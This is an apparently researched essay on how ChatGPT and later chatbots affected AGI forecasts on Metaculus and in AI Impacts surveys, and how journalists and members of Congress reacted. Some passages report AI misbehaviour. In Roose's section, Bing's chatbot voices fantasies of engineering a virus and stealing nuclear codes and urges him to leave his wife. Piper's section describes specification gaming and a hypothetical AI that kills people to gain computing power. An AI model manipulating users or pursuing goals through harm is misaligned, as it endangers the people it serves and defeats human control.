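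A system could meet the weaker definition and still be unable to do most office jobs. In April 2022 a commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) warned that the four tasks were "already almost solved" and that solving them would not automate all human work. Using ChatGPT also gave limited evidence about when a system would meet the definition. Users could see how well it conversed and understood sentences, but the original version could not read an image of an exam page or play an Atari game.

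### A fall that began before ChatGPT

In spring 2023, Metaculus's median forecasts were January 2026 for weakly general AI and October 2031 for the stricter version, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. About a year earlier they had been October 2042 and mid-2057, so the expected dates had moved up by about 17 and 26 years. The Decoder thought recent advances, especially in language models, were probably the reason.

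Most of the change between those two points came before ChatGPT's release, so comparing only those points could easily lead someone to overstate the effect of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the medians for 31 October 2022, a month before the release, as 2028 for the weaker forecast and 2040 for the stricter one. By then the weaker forecast had already moved 14 or 15 of its 17 years, and the stricter one about 17 of its 26.

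| When people made the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Early spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 20 April 2022 | February 2032 | 2045 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | – |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

Records from the time are consistent with this. Leong recorded a median of 2036 for the weaker question on 12 April 2022, six years earlier than before. Less than a week later, the newsletter *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) reported a median of 2033. The blog post *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) listed it as February 2032 on 20 April and January 2029 on 19 June. For the stricter question, a commenter in the forum discussion *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* gave a median of 2045 on 20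 April, so about 12 years of its fall had also happened by then.

In 2020, Metaculus asked what date its top forecasters would give for AGI on 1 July 2022, which turned out to be five months before ChatGPT was released. *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) shows the answer as June 2030. The median prediction was May 2035 when the question closed in late April, so some of the people predicting seem to have underestimated how much sooner top forecasters would expect AGI.

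On 9 December 2022, nine days after ChatGPT's release, the same blogger wondered whether it had "moved the needle" and thought that, if so, it had not moved it by much. That was too soon to tell, but in *Through a Glass Darkly*, published in June 2023, Alexander also found that neither ChatGPT nor GPT-4 had affected the weaker forecast very much.

Counting the change in years may understate the chatbots' effect, because a forecast of 2028 cannot move much earlier. In proportional terms, the expected wait for AGI on the stricter question roughly halved before ChatGPT, from about 35 years in early spring 2022 to about 17 or 18 at the end of October. It then halved again, to eight and a half years, by the following spring. On the weaker question, the wait fell from about 20 years to between five and six, and then to a little under three.

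For someone who wonders whether AGI will arrive during their career, a change from 17 years to eight matters at least as much as one from 35 to 17. If the two changes count equally, about half the change in the stricter forecast came after October 2022. The chatbots can explain at most that half, since forecasters also had other news and other people's warnings to consider.

### What forecasters knew in April 2022

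Alexander reports that most of the forecasters who discussed the April drop attributed it to Google's PaLM, the model whose explanations of jokes had surprised Geoffrey Hinton. PaLM's design was no more advanced than GPT-3's, but Google trained it on more powerful computers, and its performance improved about as much as the scaling curves predicted. One forecaster concluded that Google could now turn money into better models almost automatically, with "no performance ceiling in sight, and no slowdown". Another said the results had been predictable but still removed some uncertainty.

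In May, DeepMind published a paper on Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. One system with many skills is close to what the weaker question requires. Gato appeared too late to explain the April drop, but it may have contributed to the further three-year fall by 19 June.

Commenters on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) mentioned other possible causes from early 2022, including Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model that did better than larger ones because it trained on more text, and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Gwern pointed out that the stricter forecast seemed to turn around in December 2021, before any of these appeared. Another commenter thought the data were too noisy to identify the month.

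Few forecasters could have used these systems in April. Google had not opened PaLM to the public, and OpenAI's image generator had a waiting list until September. Most people on Metaculus knew the new models from papers, charts and sample images, so the April drop in their timelines was mostly a response to what they had read and seen about the models, not to using them. But these forecasters read AI papers in their spare time, and the same papers would have meant little to almost anyone else.

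Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, suggested in a comment that Alexander quotes that splashy news makes people return to a question they have neglected, and that they may then change their forecasts because they think harder about old arguments, not because of the news itself. He revisited the Metaculus question that spring after two years without forecasting on it. He wrote that his own timeline had shortened mostly because he sat down and tried to model the problem, and only a little because of what he learned at OpenAI. ChatGPT could have prompted the same kind of rethinking, whether people used it or just heard about it.

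The forecasts had also swung widely before ChatGPT. Alexander reports that the median for the weaker question started at 2055 and dropped to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared. According to a commenter on Leong's 2022 post, it was back up to 2047 by October 2021. Alexander could find almost no reason for the rise. The median then shifted by about two years between October 2022 and spring 2023, which is too little, compared with the earlier swings, to be strong evidence about ChatGPT's effect.

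### New people in the pool

A median forecast can move because new people join, even if nobody changes their mind. In the month before 12 April 2022, the number of people who had forecast on the weaker question grew from 284 to 354. About 60 of the new forecasters joined within a few days, after the new papers had drawn attention online. Commenters on Leong's post asked whether existing forecasters had changed their dates or newcomers with short timelines had arrived, but they couldn't tell from the public median.

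Newcomers could shift the median forecast even if nobody else changed their mind. Suppose 300 people have already forecast, and 60 more join who all expect AGI sooner than the rest. The median is now about the 180th date, counting from the earliest. Because the newcomers hold the first 60 places, that is the 120th of the original dates, and the old median was about the 150th. When people disagree by decades, those thirty places can span several years. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, which increases the influence of newcomers and of anyone who has just updated.

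By spring 2023, 747 people had forecast on the question, more than half of them for the first time after 12 April 2022. Some probably joined because ChatGPT had impressed them. If so, ChatGPT lowered the median by attracting new forecasters as well as by changing the minds of existing ones, and the newcomers might have given short timelines in 2021 too if asked.

The best testimony that hands-on use mattered comes from an anonymous participant in Leong's 2023 thread. Others had argued that people who followed the field should already have expected GPT-4 when they saw GPT-3. The participant replied that AI news had always had the same breathless tone as cryptocurrency scams, and that "direct access is the only way to know the difference" between a system like GPT-4 that works and IBM's Watson, which in their view did not. This explains well why someone might reasonably ignore papers but be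 persuaded by using a chatbot. However, it is one person's opinion, and the forecasters who changed their forecasts in April 2022 had evidently found papers convincing enough.

Forecasts varied more with who made them than with when they were made. In a 2022 tournament that Hadshar describes, organisers asked superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events a few months or years ahead, when an "advanced AI" would arrive. The tournament's definition was stricter than Metaculus' weak version and looser than its strong one. On 31 October, the superforecasters' median was 2060, while Metaculus gave 2028 for the weak version and 2040 for the strong one. The tournament's experts, only a few of whom specialised in AI, gave 2046. All these forecasters could read about PaLM and Gato, but the superforecasters' date was still at least 20 years later than those on Metaculus.

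In a follow-up survey after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 13% that AGI would exist by 2070. This survey used a stricter definition of AGI, so the answers can't show whether ChatGPT had changed their minds. But even after ChatGPT's release, these forecasters, who had very good records, were more sceptical than the Metaculus dates alone would suggest.

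### Where the dates went after 2023

January 2026 passed without an announcement that settled the weaker question. The median forecast for that question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020), was already October 2027 in October 2025, and by July 2026 it was August 2028. The predicted date was a little under three years away in spring 2023 and about two years away in July 2026, so over those three years it moved later almost as fast as time passed.

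This suggests that forecasters moved their dates somewhat too early in 2023, though a date with even odds will often be wrong. The question's conditions may also be part of the reason, since AI companies have little commercial incentive to enter a Turing test or prove that their best model can learn an old Atari game. A system might therefore be able to meet the conditions before anyone demonstrates it.

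The stricter forecast has been steadier. In July 2026 its date was October 2032, only a year later than it had been in spring 2023. After GPT-3, by contrast, the weaker forecast's date fell, then moved back by well over half of that fall in little more than a year. If chatbots had alarmed forecasters only briefly in 2023, the stricter date should have moved much later again as the novelty wore off. It didn't, which is consistent with chatbots having a lasting effect on forecasters' views, but each new model since then has also given people a fresh reason to keep their timelines short.

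### The researchers who waited

AI Impacts asked researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told them to consider when this would be feasible, not when companies would adopt it. Each respondent gave three estimates, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone. To get a single date, the team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

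That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in the autumn 2023 survey, and 2042 in AI Impacts' next survey, in December 2024.

The 13-year drop in 2023 fits the popular explanation much better than the Metaculus figures do. GPT-3 came out between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and the date barely moved. The 2022 survey took place that summer, after the PaLM and Gato papers, and ended about three months before ChatGPT's release. The researchers could therefore have read the papers that moved the Metaculus forecast, but their own forecast stayed at 2060 until the next survey, after chatbots had become public. AI Impacts also invited people from lists of published authors, so its sample was less likely than Metaculus' pool to fill with people excited by ChatGPT.

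The shift doesn't appear to come from the wording of the question. Half the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities, and half gave probabilities for fixed years, a wording known to produce later dates. In 2023 the 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second. Even 34 years is less than the combined figure of 37 years in the 2022 survey.

The dates themselves are less reliable. Grace and colleagues also asked researchers when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. The answer was 2116, about 70 years later than for every task, although the two questions mean nearly the same thing. The date for occupations had also moved 48 years earlier since 2022. Researchers therefore seem to have no firm idea of the year, but they expected it sooner than before under both wordings.

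None of this shows that chatbots were the cause. In the 14 months between the two surveys, Google and Anthropic also released chatbots, both open letters came out, and Hinton and Bengio gave their warnings. AI Impacts did not ask respondents whether they used ChatGPT, and it did not follow the same people from one survey to the next. Only 15% of those it contacted in 2023 took part. The further drop of five years by December 2024, when chatbots were no longer new, suggests that both steady improvement and the first encounter with chatbots mattered.

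### How surprised were the experts?

GPT-4's score on the bar exam showed what it could do, but measuring capability surprise also requires a forecast that somebody made beforehand. AI Impacts had such forecasts, because its 2022 survey also asked when AI would manage 32 specific tasks. Alexander reports that judges later ruled that ChatGPT had achieved five of them. These are the researchers' median estimates, a few months before it did so:

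| Task | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| Sort lists of numbers much longer than any in training | 5 years |
| Answer easily googled factoid questions better than an expert | 4 years |
| Answer easily googled open-ended questions better than an expert | 5 years |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite correct answer | 10 years |
| Explain an AI's choice of moves in a computer game | 9 years |

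A researcher who had expected to wait ten years for AI to give good answers to open questions, and then got one from the free ChatGPT website, had good reason to revise other estimates too. This is true even though people who have caught ChatGPT making up a fact may doubt that it beat an expert on factual questions.

However, the forecasts may not have been firm beliefs. The researchers also predicted that AI wouldn't play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a program had beaten a former champion in 2019. They predicted that two other tasks would take until 2025, although AI had accomplished both in 2021. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible problem. Someone who answers this way can be off by ten years and not feel surprised, because they never expected anything in particular.

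When Grace and colleagues repeated the task questions in 2023, the expected dates had moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. The expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but it had also been much further away than the dates for most tasks. If researchers in 2022 expected AI to master a task in 2027, an average shift would have brought the date to 2026 and reduced the wait from five years to three. The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell by a similar proportion, from 37 years to 24.

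### Sooner, but no more dangerous

Forecasters on Metaculus were estimating only when a machine would pass certain tests. The blogger who tracked their AGI date called it "the end of the world", as a joke about people who think the world will end soon after AGI arrives. AI Impacts asked its respondents about danger separately, so their answers can be used to check whether belief in catastrophe rose as timelines shortened.

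Researchers' estimates of the risk from AI rose little, if at all, between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. The average answer was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, and the median was 5% both times. When the question specified that people would be unable to control advanced AI, the average fell from 20.5% to 19.4% and the median stayed at 10%. On a broader question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, the average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

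Only about 150 people answered each of the extinction questions in 2022, so the surveys could have missed a real rise of about four percentage points in the average, but they rule out a large one. Researchers as a group therefore seem to have shortened their timelines without becoming much more convinced of catastrophic risk. A few could still have become very frightened, as Bengio did, without changing the average much.

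Respondents who had thought more about AI risk before the survey tended to give higher probabilities of disaster. Familiarity with the arguments may have made them worry, or they may have sought out the arguments because they were already worried. In the same 2023 survey, about 55% of those asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

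Concern can still rise when the estimated probability of catastrophe stays the same. A researcher might give AI a 5% chance of destroying humanity whenever it becomes powerful enough. If she moves that moment from 2060 to 2047, her total is still 5%, but more of the danger falls within her lifetime. She could give AI Impacts the same answer in both survey years and be more worried by the second.

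## Did using chatbots alarm journalists?

Columns have one advantage over Bengio's and Hinton's recollections because they are dated and published within days of the experiences they describe. Someone who wrote about ChatGPT in December 2022 had not yet seen the pause letter or heard Hinton's warnings. Three *New York Times* columnists, Kevin Roose, Ezra Klein and Thomas Friedman, wrote prominent pieces about AI between December 2022 and March 2023. Only Roose described long chatbot sessions of his own, and one of the others wrote more about extinction than he did.

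### Kevin Roose's three encounters

*The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT* (Roose, 2022) called the program the best AI chatbot ever released to the public. When Roose himself asked for a late-night comedy monologue, ChatGPT wrote dated jokes about Donald Trump leaving the Paris climate agreement. It returned a scolding message when he asked who the best Nazi was. Several of his more colourful examples came from screenshots on Twitter. In one, a user asked ChatGPT to explain AI alignment in the voice of a man who keeps bragging about his pumpkins.

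Apart from that joke, the column barely touches on the argument that machines might have the wrong goals. Roose worried about homework, wrong answers, instructions for illegal activities and perhaps mass unemployment among office workers. He ended by saying that OpenAI had an even better model coming and that "we are not ready".

He also gave a version of the popular explanation. In Lopez's *ChatGPT is Social Media's Newest Star*, a *Times* newsletter, he said that with ChatGPT a technology people had heard about "finally became real to them". But he had just been talking about AI's promised benefits, which had always seemed five years away, and he did not mention the dangers.

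His next encounter, a two-hour conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023, was much worse. When he asked about its hidden desires, it described fantasies of engineering a virus and stealing nuclear codes, and it later urged him to leave his wife. He had trouble sleeping afterward. In *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), he wrote that he no longer considered factual errors the biggest problem with such systems. He now feared that they would learn to persuade people to do harm, and might eventually carry out dangerous acts themselves.

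This is good evidence that using a chatbot can disturb someone who was unmoved by descriptions of one. Roose had tested half a dozen advanced chatbots and knew how they worked. He had rolled his eyes when Blake Lemoine claimed that Google's LaMDA was sentient. After his own conversation with Bing, he still didn't think a chatbot was sentient, and he pointed out that Bing could only talk about its destructive wishes, not act on them. But he was frightened anyway. Other people's experiences also played a part. He told the podcast host Derek Thompson (2023) that he began testing Bing's limits after seeing screenshots from users who were doing the same.

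GPT-4 affected Roose less a month later. In *GPT-4 Is Exciting and Scary*, Roose (2023) described spending a few hours asking it about a tax problem and a child's birthday party, and requesting a word nobody had ever said ("flembostriquat"). An early tester had told him that the model caused an "existential crisis". Roose didn't have one, but GPT-4 did worsen the dizzy feeling he already got whenever he thought about AI.

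By then Roose knew that Bing had been running a version of GPT-4 all along. The two chatbots were probably similar in ability, but the one OpenAI released usually refused to discuss consciousness or help with anything illegal. Bing's behaviour seems to have frightened him more than its intelligence did. The week before their long conversation, he had used it for more ordinary things and named it his favourite search engine.

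### A demonstration for Thomas Friedman

Friedman watched Craig Mundie, a former chief research and strategy officer at Microsoft, use GPT-4. Mundie had tested the model before its release, and he began by telling Friedman that it might be "mankind's greatest invention to date". He then asked it to describe Planet Word, a museum of language associated with Friedman's wife, in 400 words and then in 200. He asked for the same thing in Arabic, in Mandarin, as a Shakespearean sonnet and as a poem in which each line began with the next letter of the alphabet. Friedman wrote in *Our New Promethean Moment* (2023) that he could barely sleep that night.

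Mundie chose every task, and each involved rewriting a short description, which language models do very well. None had a single right answer that GPT-4 could visibly get wrong, as it had with the mathematical question at Bill Gates's house. Friedman marvelled at the speed of the translations but did not mention anyone checking them. He had also heard Mundie's verdict before he saw any output, so he could hardly have watched the demonstration without preconceptions.

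Friedman had good reasons to trust Mundie and some to be careful. The two had been friends for about 25 years, according to Stanford's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026). In *A Harris Presidency Is the Only Way to Stay Ahead of A.I.* (2024), Friedman credited his "tutorials" with Mundie and noted that Mundie still advised Microsoft. Planet Word's *Genesis* (2024), which announced an event with both men, called Mundie an adviser to OpenAI too. In the March 2023 column, Friedman mentioned Mundie's former job at Microsoft, his testing of GPT-4 and his seat on the museum's board, but no advisory work.

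Friedman expressed excitement and worry in roughly equal measure in the column. In the full text, which The Irish Times (2023) reprinted as *Everything, everywhere is going to change all at once*, he called AI "dual use", meaning people can use it as a tool or a weapon. He compared it to nuclear energy, which could light up a country or destroy the planet. He argued that governments had developed nuclear energy and built a system to control its spread, whereas private companies were developing AI for profit. He worried about what people would do with AI and who would govern it, and did not discuss machines escaping human control.

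Jacobin's *ChatGPT Will Never Replace Thomas Friedman* (2023) mockingly suggested that Friedman's column on GPT-4 might be the most typical he had ever written, with its opening conversation with an executive and its claim that accelerating change had made old formulas useless. If Friedman had been making the same argument about technology for years, the demonstration may have given him a new example of it rather than changed how he saw the world, though his sleepless night is evidence that the example impressed him.

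### Where Ezra Klein got his numbers

Klein (2023) gave the most direct warning of the three, arguing in *This Changes Everything* that society must either adapt much faster or make an enforceable, collective decision to slow AI down. The column appeared on 12 March, two days before GPT-4's release and ten days before the date on the pause letter.

He did not describe using a chatbot, and he mentioned "ChatGPT-like programs" only to say that later systems would make them look like toys. He based much of the column on what other people had told him or written. He had been spending time with AI developers since moving to the San Francisco area in 2018, and he often asked them why they would build something they considered so dangerous. He quoted Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, who expected AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world within years,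 and possibly within months.

Klein's most alarming figure came from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, where the median answer was a 10% chance of a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. He asked readers whether they would work on a technology they thought had a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. He reported the figure and the wording accurately, but the survey's broader question, which did not specify a failure of control, had a median of only 5%. That makes little sense if the answers are careful estimates, because the broader risk includes the narrower one and can't be smaller. Klein's question would have been almost as troubling with 5%, but giving both figures would have shown readers that the experts' answers depended heavily on the wording.

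The researchers had answered before ChatGPT came out, so Klein could have built a column around their estimate before the chatbot existed.

ChatGPT may still have made Klein more willing to believe the researchers. He admitted that he had often responded to them by thinking "these people are nuts", and that cryptocurrency enthusiasts had been just as sure of themselves. He thought AI was different because "to imagine the future you need only look closely at the present". His examples of the present included DeepMind's predictions of protein structures and a woman who had left her boyfriend after downloading the companion chatbot Replika. He presented both as things he had read about. If so, working systems made old warnings more believable to him, as the popular explanation holds, but he need not have used any of those systems himself.

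Ezra Klein's podcast suggests that ChatGPT did not alarm him immediately. In early January, his guest on The Ezra Klein Show's *A Skeptical Take on the A.I. Revolution* (2023) was the AI critic Gary Marcus. In a February column republished by Portside, Klein drew on a warning from the writer Ted Chiang and argued that people were too fixated on what AI could do. He thought it more important to ask how it would be used and who would decide. He assumed his readers already knew about Roose's nighttime conversation with Bing.

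After GPT-4 came out, Klein called its capabilities "stunning, and in some cases, chilling" in *My View on A.I.*, a New York Times audio commentary on his views and how he had reached them. For further listening, he recommended his interviews with Sam Altman, Brian Christian and Marcus. He would naturally credit reading and interviews, since they are a columnist's job, but he could easily have mentioned a conversation with ChatGPT too if one had been important in forming his views.

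### Kelsey Piper's warning in 2018

Kelsey Piper was concerned about AI risk before ChatGPT existed. In December 2018 she published *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* in Vox, the news site that Klein had co-founded and where he still worked. She acknowledged that the AI of the time was nowhere near as smart as a person, and wrote that harm was limited because the systems could do so little.

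Piper took her evidence from researchers. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind had compiled a list of programs that met their stated goals in ways their makers didn't intend. In one case, researchers wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump, and scored them by how high their feet rose off the ground. The creatures grew into tall poles and flipped over. Piper then described a far more capable system whose goal is to estimate some number as confidently as possible. It calculates that using all the world's computers would increase its confidence, so it releases a biological weapon to kill the people who would get in its way.

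The pole-shaped creatures and the murderous calculator both have a goal that leaves out something people care about, but they differ in capability. Capability is the only part of the argument on which ChatGPT later provided much evidence. Piper was worried enough to write before that evidence existed. She argued that computing power was still getting cheaper and that experts had been badly wrong before about how far off a breakthrough was.

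But she is only one person, and an unusually receptive one. CHAI (2018), a Berkeley research centre, noted that her article, which quoted its members Stuart Russell and Rosie Campbell, appeared in a section of Vox devoted to high-impact causes, including AI safety. A writer for that section was much more likely than most journalists to take the argument seriously. Klein's case suggests that the argument alone did not convince everyone who heard it. He had talked to AI developers for years and worked at the site that published Piper's article, but he still often thought the people who feared disaster were nuts.

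Klein interviewed Piper a week after GPT-4's release, for *Freaked Out?*, an episode of The Ezra Klein Show. They discussed why she had become more optimistic that year about regulators keeping up with AI. She had been afraid before most people had heard of the problem, so she may have seen wider concern as good news.

The novelist Mary Gaitskill also wrote, in UnHerd, that AI frightened her before she used a chatbot, for reasons that included fraud, faked video and fighter drones. She recalled being "somewhat repelled" when her editor first suggested conversing with one. She then came across Roose's conversation with Bing.

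### Reviewers who were unimpressed

Other writers judged ChatGPT as a product. *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?* lists, among early coverage, Mike Pearl's Mashable article of 3 December, headlined "amazing, creative, and totally wrong", and Ian Bogost's *Atlantic* article of 7 December, headlined "ChatGPT Is Dumber Than You Think". Farhad Manjoo's *Times* column that month, *ChatGPT Has a Devastating Sense of Humor* (2022), was evidently about its jokes. Judging by the headlines, none of the three pieces was about catastrophe.

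One journalist who tested GPT-4 was impressed but not alarmed. In a review carried by Gulf News, the writer gave it ten sample logical reasoning questions like those on the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, and was most impressed that it got nearly all of them right. The writer also described what GPT-4 could and couldn't do, and warned that it still made up information at random.

Journalists' findings depended a lot on what they asked. Checking a chatbot's facts will turn up errors, for example, while giving it an exam will produce a score. Roose got disturbing answers when he asked Bing about its darkest desires, but when he asked it that night for help buying a rake, it listed things to consider and added some links.

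### Four writers as evidence

| Writer | What they used or saw | Whose judgement they relied on | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper, December 2018 | No chatbot | AI researchers and philosophers | Human extinction |
| Roose, December 2022 | Some prompts and many screenshots | His own and other users' | Homework, jobs, wrong answers |
| Roose, February 2023 | Two hours with Bing | Mostly his own | Manipulation, and perhaps later dangerous acts by AI |
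| Klein, March 2023 | No session described | AI developers and a survey | Loss of control and the speed of change |
| Friedman, March 2023 | A demonstration of GPT-4 | Craig Mundie's and his own | Misuse and private control |

Journalists did not have to use a chatbot to become alarmed about extinction, since Piper wrote her article four years before ChatGPT. But one evening with Bing did change what Roose worried about.

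These accounts can't show how common either experience was, because journalists who felt much the same after using ChatGPT had little reason to write about it, as did researchers who felt that way. Three of these four writers worked for the same newspaper and at least sometimes responded to one another's work, so their agreement that something important was happening is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

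A column is also an incomplete record of what its author did. Klein may have used ChatGPT every day that winter without mentioning it, and a writer who was frightened by a chatbot might still cite a survey because it sounds more respectable than their own fear. The columns are more reliable evidence of which reasons these writers thought would persuade readers. Klein, who wrote more about extinction than Roose or Friedman, cited researchers' testimony and a survey figure.

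## Did using chatbots alarm legislators and officials?

Legislators and officials had the power to impose the slowdown in AI that Ezra Klein could only call for. In 2023 American politicians had ChatGPT write speeches for them, watched friends and executives use it, and attended lectures on how it worked. Many were impressed and some were worried, but most of the worries they described to reporters were about cheating, fraud, political bias or fake voices. It is hard to find a politician who said that using a chatbot had made them fear a catastrophe.

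### From empty meetings to crowded briefings

Congress held its first hearing on AI in 2016. A year later, members of the House of Representatives started a caucus, or voluntary group, for lawmakers interested in AI. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat who took over the caucus in 2018, estimated that only about 18 or 20 of the House's 435 members came to a typical session, according to a June 2023 report carried by Gulf News. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian who co-led the European Parliament's work on AI, contacted the caucus in 2020, when there seemed to be little political momentum in Washington. When he visited in May 2023, he found "a different mood".

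By June lawmakers were crowding into briefings, and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer said his office had met with close to 100 outside experts. The number of AI-related bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023, according to counts cited in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). State legislators introduced another 191 in 2023, more than five times as many as the year before, though only 14 became law.

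The caucus grew. In *The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse*, Goba (2023) put its membership at 32 in February. She later told a podcast host, in Hendrix's *Of Legislators and Large Language Models* (2023), that it had started with five people a couple of years earlier, which is hard to reconcile with McNerney's 18 or 20. Members also told her that some colleagues still had no interest in the subject.

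ChatGPT's sudden fame is the obvious explanation for the crowds, but attending a briefing doesn't show that a lawmaker was alarmed. Lawmakers might go because constituents are asking about AI or because a rival country is developing it. Goba repeatedly heard members say that they didn't want China to overtake the United States or steal its technology, and she expected national security fears to move Washington first. Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who co-chaired the caucus, planned to work with the Commerce Department to end exports of American AI technology to China. A legislator with McCaul's concerns could take public action on AI without being surprised by a chatbot or fearing that one would escape control.

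### Lawmakers try it for themselves

In January 2023 Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written. Lieu had prompted the program himself, asking it to write as if it were him. The resolution asked Congress to ensure that people developed AI safely and ethically, and in a way that respected Americans' rights and privacy. He thought it looked like any other resolution. In Spectrum News' *Lieu's ChatGPT resolution seeks better understanding of AI* (2023), he called it an example of how deceptive AI could be and worried that teachers could no longer tell whether a student had written an essay.

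Lieu also expected AI to improve quickly. He compared current AI to a horse-drawn wagon that would become "a jet airplane with a personality" in just a few years. But the dangers he named were about people passing off a machine's writing as their own. His choice of task may be part of the reason, since resolutions follow a standard form that a language model can copy easily, and ChatGPT was bound to look like a good impersonator. He also seems to have planned the resolution to get his colleagues' attention, in which case he was probably concerned before he typed the prompt.

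Other offices used the chatbot for everyday work. Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, was one of the first members to read a speech written by ChatGPT on the House floor, and some congressional staff told Goba that they were using it to answer constituents. One staff member had asked it for an opinion article and found the result poor, but thought its pitch for the article was better. After a few weeks of using the program for letters to constituents, staff may not find it threatening.

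Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, gave the clearest account of being surprised by the technology's capabilities. At 72 he was studying for a master's degree in machine learning, and he thought he was probably a little better informed than average. "We've all been stunned by ChatGPT," he told Goba, adding that he was really surprised it had already arrived. The worry he mentioned was that children could cheat their way through school. Like Yoshua Bengio, Beyer knew something about the technology and had expected it to take longer. But he had no comparable theory of what such models lacked, so the surprise gave him less reason to revise his views about machines more capable than people.

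Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who already had a master's degree in AI, told Goba that he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to his colleagues that the biggest risks did not include "an army of evil robots with red laser eyes taking over the world". He said this more than five weeks before the date on the pause letter, so some members of Congress were evidently bringing up a machine takeover before the year's famous warnings. They may have got the idea from ChatGPT, but his description of the robots suggests that it came from films.

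### Friends, dinners and a cloned voice

Lambert, Raasch and Vargas (2023), in *AI is 'intimidating,' 'dangerous'*, asked members of Congress about AI at the end of March, just after the pause letter made the news. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said a friend had demonstrated ChatGPT to her and that its capabilities were "kind of intimidating". She thought the potential for mischief and misuse was high. Her reaction is the best evidence that a demonstration could unsettle a legislator, although she feared what people would do with the program rather than what it might do by itself.

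Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, called the chatbot "very dangerous" and said she had become very familiar with it after a subcommittee hearing on cybersecurity. She seems to have been part of a group that asked it questions, which is close to hands-on use. But the danger she described was that its answers leaned left politically. A count of politicians who called AI dangerous in 2023 would still have grouped her with people who feared extinction.

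Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, said he was "not very" familiar with such systems, but he was amazed by what he saw and wanted regulatory oversight. Dan Meuser, a Pennsylvania Republican, thought he knew them about as well as most people and wanted the country to embrace them. Four quick answers to reporters can't establish a pattern, but Graham's shows that a legislator could call for regulation with little experience of the technology.

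In May, Sam Altman had dinner with a group of lawmakers and showed them how ChatGPT could write a speech for the chamber floor. According to Gulf News, they were amused. Altman had chosen a harmless task that made ChatGPT look good, and his company wanted a say in how Congress regulated it. Sarah West, who ran the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thought intimate events like the dinner helped explain why lawmakers were so friendly to Altman at a hearing that month.

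Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, opened that hearing on 16 May with a very different demonstration, a clone of his own voice reading a statement that ChatGPT had written. The text could have passed for the work of any Senate aide. The voice made it disturbing, because listeners heard Blumenthal apparently say something he had never said. He had planned the demonstration, so it is better evidence of what he thought would alarm other people than of what had alarmed him.

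### Who explained AI to Congress

Lawmakers probably learned more about AI from other people than from trying it. In late March, Axios (2023) asked whom they were turning to. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, had met with Altman and the head of another AI company, and with Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist who ran the Center for Humane Technology. They had discussed regulation, national security and projections of the technology's development. Microsoft's president had come to Washington within weeks of ChatGPT's release. IBM spoke at a briefing for the caucus, and DeepMind sent staff for a week of meetings.

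Professors from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology taught more basic sessions. At one in June, some lawmakers asked how AI learns and where it gets its data. Someone who needs to ask this could be very impressed by GPT-4 but unable to reach Bengio's conclusion, which depended on a guess about how OpenAI had built the model. These lawmakers had to rely on other people's forecasts of what would come next.

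Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, argued that this was unavoidable because nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible. West called that a convenient story for the companies. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, told Goba that lawmakers needed to use AI themselves to regulate it. A senator who has caught ChatGPT inventing a fact is better placed to question a sales pitch, but using ChatGPT doesn't help much in judging a claim about a system that doesn't exist yet.

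Other groups also competed with the companies for influence in Congress. Fortune (2023) summarised a Politico investigation into congressional fellows, who are temporary staff paid from outside Congress. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on catastrophic AI risk, was paying for fellows who worked on AI or a closely related issue with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators closest to Schumer on AI legislation. It also paid for a fellow in Blumenthal's office who had come from OpenAI. According to Politico, the fellows had close ties to a network that was urging Washington to focus on long-term risks, and critics feared that this would distract Congress from more immediate rules for technology companies.

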